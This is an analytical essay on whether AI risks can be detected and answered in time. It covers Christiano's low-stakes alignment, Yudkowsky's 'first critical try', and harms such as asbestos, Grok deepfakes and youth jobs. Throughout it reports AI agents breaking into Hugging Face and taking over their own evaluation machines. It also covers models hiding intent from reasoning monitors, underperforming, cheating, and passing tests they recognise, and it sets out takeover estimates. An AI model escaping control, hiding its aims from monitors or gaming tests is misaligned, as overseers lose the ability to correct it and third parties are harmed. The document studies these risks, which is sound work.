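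Better detection would help against a botnet that grew over days or weeks. If it spread in minutes, network operators would have to trust an automatic system to cut off traffic without human approval. Building such defences makes sense even if Amodei's forecast is wrong, because they also work against ordinary worms. Slowing AI development has much greater downsides, so the case for it depends far more on whether he is right.

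## Would a loss of control over AI systems be noticed and stopped in time?

**Loss of control** means people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can be brief, as when an agent ignores an instruction and its operators switch it off a few minutes later. It could also be permanent, if the system stops people from switching it off or does irreversible damage before they try. Developers already deal with brief failures by noticing them and changing the system. This works only while people can still change the system and the damage done in the meantime is small enough to accept.

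### When retraining can keep up

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots with people's ratings of their answers, set out this condition in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend.) He calls a setting **low-stakes** if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

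Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to approve refunds. When fraudsters invent a trick, the assistant approves some false claims. The shop adds those cases to the training data, and the assistant learns to reject them. Nobody has to predict the trick, because each false refund costs the shop little.

Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes a mistake into account. The system can then do at most ρk of damage before anyone corrects it. Christiano's goal is that over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with a well-behaved system should grow no faster than:

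ρ × k × √T

If a bad refund costs up to $100 and retraining lags by ten decisions, ρk is $1,000. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula gives a shortfall of $100,000 over 10,000 decisions and $1 million over a million decisions. The average shortfall per decision falls from $10 to $1, so the shop keeps losing money to new tricks, but the losses shrink relative to its business.

Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind only for a simple class of problems that excludes modern AI models, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for modern models. The argument also assumes that people can score each decision correctly. If the shop cannot tell false claims from honest ones, retraining will not help, however small the refunds are. Christiano adds that even without a sudden takeover, a society could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody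 understands.

In a **high-stakes** setting, a few decisions made before retraining could do unacceptable damage, so good average performance is not enough. Christiano's low-stakes condition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because either could leave people unable to correct them.

How much damage a model can do with one bad decision depends on what it has access to. If a shop lets its refund assistant make payments from the company's main bank account, one bad decision could bankrupt the company. Developers can therefore make retraining a workable way to deal with mistakes by restricting a system's access, but they have to do that before anything goes wrong.

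### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restrictions of this sort will not be enough. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a broad range of intellectual work. His argument rests on six claims:

- Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure.
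- Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.
- Some problems appear only late. A system has no real option of overpowering its makers until it is able to, and a fix that worked on a weaker system may fail on a stronger one.
- Ability may grow in a burst that defeats many safeguards at about the same time.
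- A capable system can hide its failure by behaving as its makers want while they are checking.
- No developer can avoid the problem by refusing to build such a system, because others will. Yudkowsky expected about five more developers to reach that level within two years of the first.

He concludes that people have to get the essentials right on the "first critical try". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that researchers would solve it if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked. He also accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. But he argues that nobody can rehearse the step from a system that could not kill everyone to one that could.

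One reply to the claim about bursts of ability is that progress will be gradual. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, safeguards that worked last time will probably work again, and developers can raise the stakes a little at a time. But a small gain in ability can have large consequences if it lets a system do something new, such as keep itself running after its operators try to shut it down. Progress may also be too fast for developers to learn much between steps. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano described data suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within the previous 6 to 12 months.

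Another reply is that the important problems appear early enough for developers to find and fix them in weaker systems. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe such a plan, called Bumpers. Developers look for signs that a model has the wrong aims, correct it and test again until the signs are gone. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why the problem looks so hard. They continue monitoring the model after release. The plan relies on the hypothesis that a fairly small number of rounds will probably be enough.

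Yudkowsky argues that to stop a loss of control in time, researchers would have to predict every dangerous problem, produce a realistic version of it early, and find a solution that still works on a more capable system. The evidence since he wrote is mixed. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Some of the predicted problems have therefore appeared while people can still study them. But he also finds that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If the warning signs disappear after a few rounds of correction, developers may have fixed the problem or only made it harder to see.

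Another reply is that many partial failures will come first, so people will be able to recover from the first serious attempt to escape control. A system might act too early, or take over one company's computers and get no further. Suppose that ten systems try to escape and people have a 20% chance of noticing each attempt. If the chances are independent, people will notice at least one attempt about 89% of the time. If all ten systems hide their actions with the same method, which works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still only 20%. Models from the same developer have similar training, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

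Noticing an attempt also helps only if people can still contain it. Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt that an incident could escalate until humanity could not recover, and considers this a key disagreement. He believes it could, but lists several ways it might end better. The system might get the score it wanted and stop seeking control, or be deterred by the risks. People might also notice in time. These outcomes are plausible, but a developer that relied on them would be trusting the aims of a system that had already escaped its control.

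### Why the failure may be hard to see

Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might change its behaviour because people are watching for problems. Human criminals also hide, but investigators can sometimes catch them through witnesses or mistakes. With an AI system, much of the evidence comes from the system itself, including its test results and its written reasoning.

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the steps a model writes out before it acts, while other programs monitor the model's internal state, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of monitoring "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

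Weak results can be ambiguous too. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. In general, a low score alone is not enough to tell whether a model lacks the ability or is holding back.

A loss of control could become harder to notice as AI systems do more of the building and checking of other AI systems. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow. People would then depend on AI to review AI. If the reviewing system had the same faults as the system under review, it might fail to report them.

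An AI system that conceals its actions leaves less time to respond, because the harm continues while it goes unnoticed. Developers therefore need evidence that the system cannot influence, such as network records kept on separate machines. One of the lessons in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

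### The incidents of 2026

Several companies reported in 2026 that their AI systems had acted outside the limits their operators intended. The table shows when each incident happened, when somebody detected it, and when the public learned of it. An empty cell means the date is not known.

| Incident | Occurrence | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | | 30 July |
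| Incident involving Google's AI | May | | Google confirmed it in September |
| Incident involving OpenAI and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | OpenAI knew of it in August | |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed during the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI on 21 July |
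| A Meta model gets around another company's security | | | Early August |
| An OpenAI agent goes beyond its limits during training | 20 September | | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face breach has the most detailed public timeline. The agents gained administrator control of several groups of the company's computers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own models were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating an attack on its own systems and revoking stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke more credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

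Hugging Face, the victim, therefore detected the attack before the developer did, and ended it two days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. A malfunctioning agent could do much more damage in nine days if it kept spreading, or if its target had weaker security staff.

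Safeguards on other companies' models made that response harder. Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, according to The Record. The company used an open-weight model from China instead.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's first notice described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that a fuller reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customer content, and that later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted. Even so, nobody has reported damage that Hugging Face could not recover from.

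The delays in the other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident at least six weeks after it happened. At least three months passed between Google's incident and its confirmation, and between Anthropic's earliest incident and its disclosure, but either company may have known much sooner. Late disclosure prevents other developers from checking their own systems for the same fault, though the developer involved can still respond.

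Detection may have become faster after the summer. OpenAI found and reported the September incident within five days, whereas it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began. But these are only two incidents, and a developer should notice trouble more easily in its own training run than at another company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and halts any flagged workload that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes, but these times are unaudited.

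If OpenAI can meet those times, it could have interrupted the Hugging Face attack long before the agents controlled several clusters. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the alert comes within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The target would then cover only the time after detection and would not account for actions the system missed.

There is also little independent evidence about detection. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the following week, when OpenAI was working out what had happened.

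These incidents support detecting and responding to failures of this size, but they are much weaker evidence that this approach would work against a more capable system that tries to hide its aims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did coordinate out of their operators' sight, but they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct their actions. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the incidents may exaggerate how easily models escape ordinary safeguards.

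The list also favours optimism because it includes only incidents that somebody found. It cannot show what share of all failures people detect. A developer could estimate that share by secretly planting failures in its own systems and counting how many its monitors catch. The estimate would still be too high if a system hid its failures better than people had hidden the planted ones.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

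Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026 and serves on its safety committee. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, while anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as one person facing the US military. He put the chance at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes it will be much lower because they will take more care, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high.

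The Hugging Face breach was central to Christiano's case. Besides attacking another company, the agents took over the OpenAI computers running their evaluation. He argues that this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

How alarming this is depends on how hard those last steps are. If more capable models trained in a similar way would readily take them, the breach was close to a rehearsal for a real loss of control. The resemblance matters much less if training a model to get high scores rarely gives it an ambition to overpower people. The breach is too little evidence to tell which is true, because it shows only what the agents did to pass one test, and they might act differently with more ability and a harder goal.

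In September, Christiano estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over one year and 15% over three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By 16 November he thought the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He stresses that any probability he gives is a subjective opinion, since there is no reliable model or set of past cases to calculate it from, so the change reflects his growing concern rather than a measured increase in the danger.

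The speed of recent progress had surprised him. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also cited a test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. He inferred that AI might soon speed up AI research. He raised his estimate of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

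Outsiders cannot check all of this. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results they saw. A government would need better access than that to know how much time it had left.

The journalist Joe Wilkins (2026) argues in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* that Christiano's actions undermine his position. Wilkins asks why researchers who believed their company's products might wipe out humanity wouldn't spend all their time trying to shut the work down. Christiano had explained in September that he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Readers may doubt that a board member can achieve this, but Wilkins's objection is about Christiano's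 consistency, not the evidence about AI systems.

Infobae relays a more general caution from Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to leave the matter there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, which is a stronger reason for doubt, but slow adoption offers little reassurance about models that developers use inside their own laboratories.

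According to Mowshowitz, Christiano himself thinks companies' methods of assessing and governing risk are probably too undeveloped for them to spot the first signs of trouble and respond properly. Even if a company did notice and paused after building a very powerful system, someone might steal the system or its methods and could then continue with fewer precautions.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the board member's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, though he admits that few people share this view. He expects the repairs to take months, possibly six to 12, and sees a meaningful risk of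 takeover within six to 12 months. On his estimates, a company that waited for a clear sign of trouble before starting the repairs could finish them too late.

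## Do slowly accumulating harms leave time to respond?

An **accumulating harm** consists of many small effects that add up over several years, none of them catastrophic alone. For example, a few employers stop hiring beginners, or some people come to trust a chatbot more than their friends. Nobody has to stop such a harm within minutes, as they would a fast computer worm, so detecting and responding may work, but only if people notice the trend, agree on its cause and can still reverse it.

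### Two faults that companies tried to fix

OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and took five days to withdraw it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the previous version back by the following Tuesday and that paying customers were due to get it back later that day.

OpenAI had not tested for flattery before release. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. People often enjoy flattery, so asking whether they liked the model was a poor way to find this fault. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thinks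 this helped to weaken the training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's response worked partly because the change was sudden. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, users might never have noticed, and staff would have had no obviously good version to restore.

The response to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, was slower and less complete. Users posted photos of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to undress them.

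| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First reports of users asking Grok to undress women in photos |
| Late December 2025 | The requests become a trend on X |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
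| 14 January | xAI announces that X users can no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines also blocks Grok temporarily |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| June | Users are still making sexual deepfakes with Grok |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

X's first restriction left other ways to make the images. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that the restriction turned making unlawful images into "a premium service", according to PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026). In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate how X handled images that users shared, but not the separate Grok service's creation of illegal images, because the law did not cover it. Ofcom was still issuing updates on the case in October.

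X also had to look for such problems in advance, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In early December the Commission had still not decided its case.

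Even if a perfect fix to Grok had blocked all new images, it would not have ended the harm to the people already pictured, because a company cannot retrieve copies that strangers have saved, and victims may never know who has them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* reports that Daisy Dixon, whom users had repeatedly used Grok to undress in pictures, told the BBC that she felt "humiliated".

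### Damage that appears decades later

Both companies at least knew what was causing the harm and could see it happening. With a slower harm, people may notice the effects late, disagree about the cause, or depend on the product too much to give it up. The harm may also weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

Suppose a product fatally injures 1,000 people a year, but each victim falls ill only after 30 years. By the time the first 1,000 are ill, the product has injured 30,000. If officials then take ten years to ban it, the total reaches 40,000, and people keep falling ill for 30 years after the ban.

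Asbestos is a slowly accumulating harm that governments took decades to control. The diseases it causes, including cancers, typically appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards that governments were slow to control, dates the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the harm to workers. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in factories in 1931 and banned the material in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. The collection also cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to one deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

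Governments acted much faster on CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about them in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, 13 years after the warning, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Even so, CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around 2066.

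Few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The harm was also easy to measure. British scientists had recorded ozone levels at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, so they could show how far the levels had fallen. Few of the slow harms people fear from AI have such a clear measure or long record.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

For example, researchers can measure the trend in young Americans' job prospects but do not agree about it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement",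 they put the gap at 19%.

A relative gap does not show how many jobs have disappeared. The gap would be about 19% if employment fell by 19% in exposed jobs and stayed level elsewhere, or if it fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 11% elsewhere.

Other researchers have found no such effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), studied Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They ruled out average changes of more than 1% in pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no clear disruption across the American labour market 33 months after the release.

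These results are compatible with the Stanford finding. Young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they barely affect a national average, and a study of employed people can miss those who were never hired. Both studies are also more than a year old.

A third possibility is that something other than AI may have hurt exposed jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. Other possible causes include American interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. The Stanford economists account for problems that affect a whole company by comparing jobs within the same firm. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company short of money might cut junior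 programmers before other staff.

More years of data may settle the dispute, but waiting for them will hurt people who can't find a first job now. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less and took roughly ten years to catch up.

### When people depend on the cause

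OpenAI could easily withdraw the GPT-4o update because few people had had time to become attached to it. When the company replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

A technology is harder to withdraw once people have stopped maintaining the alternative. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people can stop maintaining it even before AI can do the job. If students expect AI to replace translators, fewer of them will study translation, and companies will spend money on AI that they might have spent on training. A country that later regretted this would need years to train new translators. Competition also makes withdrawal harder, because a company that went back to using only human staff could lose business to rivals that kept using AI.

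Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence over society through this kind of dependence. People now influence governments and markets partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies need them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Companies need workers and customers. For over a century, workers have received about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

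If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, where citizens have less influence because the government depends less on their taxes. An AI-funded government with automated police and soldiers could ignore its population more completely than an oil state can.

This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Each company or ministry might adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and each system might do exactly what its owner asked. The economy could grow quickly throughout, so the usual measures of success would not reveal the harm.

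Attempts to repair one part of society could also weaken another. Suppose automation makes most people unemployed and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but people then rely on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. The companies would also have more money to spend on influencing policy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and public attitudes.

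### Can small harms end in collapse?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might keep running smoothly after people have lost control of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, focuses more on a society that becomes too fragile to survive a shock. She calls an existential risk **decisive** if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An **accumulative** risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

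Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, but smaller harms reduce that capacity by 5 each year. A shock of size 40 would be manageable in the first year. After 13 years the capacity would be 35, and the same shock would cause a collapse. Until then, officials might see nothing alarming in records of damage, so they would have to measure the remaining capacity as well as the harm already done.

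Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has damaged trust, surveillance has discouraged people from speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which hinders the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

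She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread globally, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The cyberattack in her example is also an enormous shock in itself, and governments could try to prevent it whether or not society had become fragile.

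Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who dislike what AI is doing to them can strike, protest, pass laws or refuse to use it. Jedlička argues that technology may make something possible, but people decide whether to do it, so a long slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely. However, he also thinks fear of powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI exists.

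The response to Grok gives Jedlička some support, because three countries blocked it within weeks of the requests becoming a trend. But the images were public and plainly offensive, while a fall in hiring has no obvious victim. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss whether governments, markets and culture would keep one another in check, but argue that the connections between them can spread the damage, as the tobacco example shows.

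A loss of influence may also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) would count it as an existential catastrophe only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence. Handing decisions to AI does not prove this, because people may keep the right to take them back. Their ability to regain influence depends largely on how completely AI replaces human work. If governments still need millions of people to keep hospitals and power stations running, those people can refuse to cooperate, but a strike achieves little if governments need almost nobody.

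### What monitoring would require

Testing an AI model before release reveals little about these harms, because the same model could cause mass unemployment in one country and very little in another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to people who cannot afford basic necessities. According to the paper, managing that risk depends in large part on how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income. Companies' own rules may not cover these harms either. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks in April 2025.

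Governments therefore need to start measuring conditions in society before the harm is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much widely read or watched material people still create. Statistics offices would have to start collecting most of these figures now to have a baseline.

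A simple calculation shows why an early start matters. Suppose something falls by an amount b each year, while the yearly figures also vary at random by about s. With n yearly figures, analysts can be reasonably confident that the decline is real once:

b ≥ 2s × √(12 / (n³ − n))

If workers' share of income falls by half a percentage point a year and the random variation is one point, analysts need six yearly figures to detect the decline, and by then the share will have fallen by 2.5 points. If it falls by only a tenth of a point a year, they need 17 figures, but the share will have fallen by just 1.6 points. A slower harm therefore takes longer to detect but does less damage before it is detected, as long as somebody measures it from the beginning and its effects are not delayed like those of asbestos. Real economic figures often stay high or low for several years at a time, so detection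 would usually take longer than in these examples.

Governments also need to decide in advance how large a change requires action. Otherwise each year's figure may look acceptable because it is only slightly worse than the last, and companies that profit from the trend can always ask for more evidence. Kasirzadeh wants a network of agencies to watch different sectors and share signs that the combined damage is approaching a critical threshold, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She does not specify where the thresholds should be.

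A government can respond once a harm reaches a set threshold, even if people still disagree about the cause. If the US government had decided in 2022 to act once the employment gap for young workers reached 10%, the Stanford figures would have triggered a response by August 2025. The government could have paid for apprenticeships, which help young people whether AI or high interest rates caused the gap. Restricting the use of AI at work would need much stronger evidence, because it would achieve little if interest rates were the cause.

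Finally, a particular body must have both the duty and the power to act. Ofcom was willing to investigate Grok but lacked authority over part of the service, and X decided for itself which risks to include in its reports. The Montreal Protocol gives governments a clearer duty to reassess its limits at least every four years in light of new evidence. The 1987 agreement required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century, but governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and industrialised countries had almost entirely stopped making the gases by 1996.

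## Do smaller failures come first, and do institutions act on them?

Scientists could track ozone loss for years, but a sudden catastrophe gives them no trend to track. Detecting and responding can protect people from a sudden catastrophe only if a **warning shot** comes first and someone acts on it. A warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a danger before a much larger failure of the same kind.

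In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, expected small-scale misuse to be noticed first and to serve as a warning. He was referring to models that run on the developer's own computers and that customers reach through an API, so the developer can cut off their access. The expectation is reasonable, since far more people can steal a password than can black out a region. But in the same post, he doubted that past attempts to get around safeguards would show much about how well a new model would withstand a skilled team. He thought this kind of evidence made no sense if even one team's success would be unacceptable.

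### How much warning to expect

Suppose people notice small failures at an average rate of a per year, and catastrophes happen at an average rate of b per year. Both occur at random and independently of each other. The chance that the first small failure comes at least T years before the first catastrophe is:

a / (a + b) × e^(−bT)

The fraction is the chance that a small failure comes first. The exponential term is the chance that no catastrophe follows within the T years institutions need to act. If there are four small failures a year and one catastrophe every five years (b = 0.2), and institutions need one year, the chance that they get a warning and have time to act on it is 0.952 × 0.819, or about 78%. In about 5% of cases the catastrophe comes without warning, and in the remaining 17% it comes less than a year after the warning.

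With these numbers, more small failures would hardly help. Even if one happened every day, the chance would be only 82%. Acting within a month instead of a year would raise it to 94%.

The starting figures are invented, and the assumptions matter more than the figures. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a usable warning at least a year ahead |
|---|---|
| Original example | 78% |
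| Models can cause small failures for a year before they can cause a catastrophe | 95% |
| The yearly rate of catastrophe starts at 0.2 and doubles every year | 67% |
| People notice only one small failure in ten | 55% |
| A failure is as likely to be catastrophic as small (a and b are both 0.2) | 41% |
| Small failures reveal the cause of only half of the catastrophes | 39% |

As AI capability rises, models may become able to do minor damage well before they can do major damage, which would give institutions time to prepare. But if the danger grows while institutions are still preparing, a delay that was acceptable one year may be too long the next.

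The row with equal rates comes closest to describing a contagious pathogen. A release may die out by chance or grow into a pandemic, with little in between, so there may be few small failures to learn from.

An attacker planning one large attack is harder to prepare for, because they have good reason to avoid smaller ones that would alert the victims. Other criminals will still cause small failures, but those may reveal nothing about the plan. An AI system with the wrong aims could behave the same way. Stein-Perlman did not extend his reassurance to such systems, and warned that one might act catastrophically so rarely that it never did so during testing.

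A catastrophe can also have a different cause from the failures before it. A developer could learn from the Hugging Face break-in to isolate its tests, but that would teach it little about stopping a customer from designing a virus. If either problem applies to half of all catastrophes, the chance of a useful warning falls by half, no matter how many small failures people study.

The record so far supports Stein-Perlman's claim better for AI agents than for biology. At least six incidents involving agents became public in 2026, and none was catastrophic. There is no comparable series of small engineered outbreaks. Of the ten incidents Gomez and colleagues examined, the closest is an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison that does not spread between people. The authorities stopped it, and nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

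### What a clean record can show

A lack of disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often look for the largest p at which a clean record would still occur at least 5% of the time. For more than a few dozen trials, that p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this **rule of three**, a machine that has worked 300 times without failing could still fail up to 1% of the time.

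A record without failures is useful evidence about harms that could occur in any conversation. If a chatbot has held a million conversations without giving a particular kind of dangerous advice, the rate is probably below three in a million. But a service that holds a billion conversations a year could still give that advice up to 3,000 times a year.

For a catastrophe, the natural trial to count is often a year or a serious attempt, and there have been few of either. Ten years without a disaster would be compatible with a rate of about 0.3 a year. At the rate of 0.2 in the example above, ten years would pass without a disaster about 13% of the time. Ruling out an annual chance above one in a thousand from the record alone would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

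ChatGPT has been available for only about four years. The 3/n approximation is poor for so few years, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 53% a year. The actual risk could be far lower, but the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far can't settle whether it is 0.1% or 10% a year. That would require other evidence, such as tests of what models can do.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Developers release more capable models every few months, so a safe year with last year's models is only partial evidence about this year's. Tests are also not independent trials if a model can recognise them. A model that misbehaved at random in one of every 10,000 tasks, whether or not it was being tested, would have a 97% chance of passing 300 tests, then misbehave about 100 times in a million real tasks. A model that recognised tests and misbehaved only outside them could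 pass any number of tests.

### What companies did after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI reacted quickly to its September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models, tightened security and blocked internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

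OpenAI also used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. The warning from OpenAI's failed safeguards therefore led to a repair that also protects many other companies.

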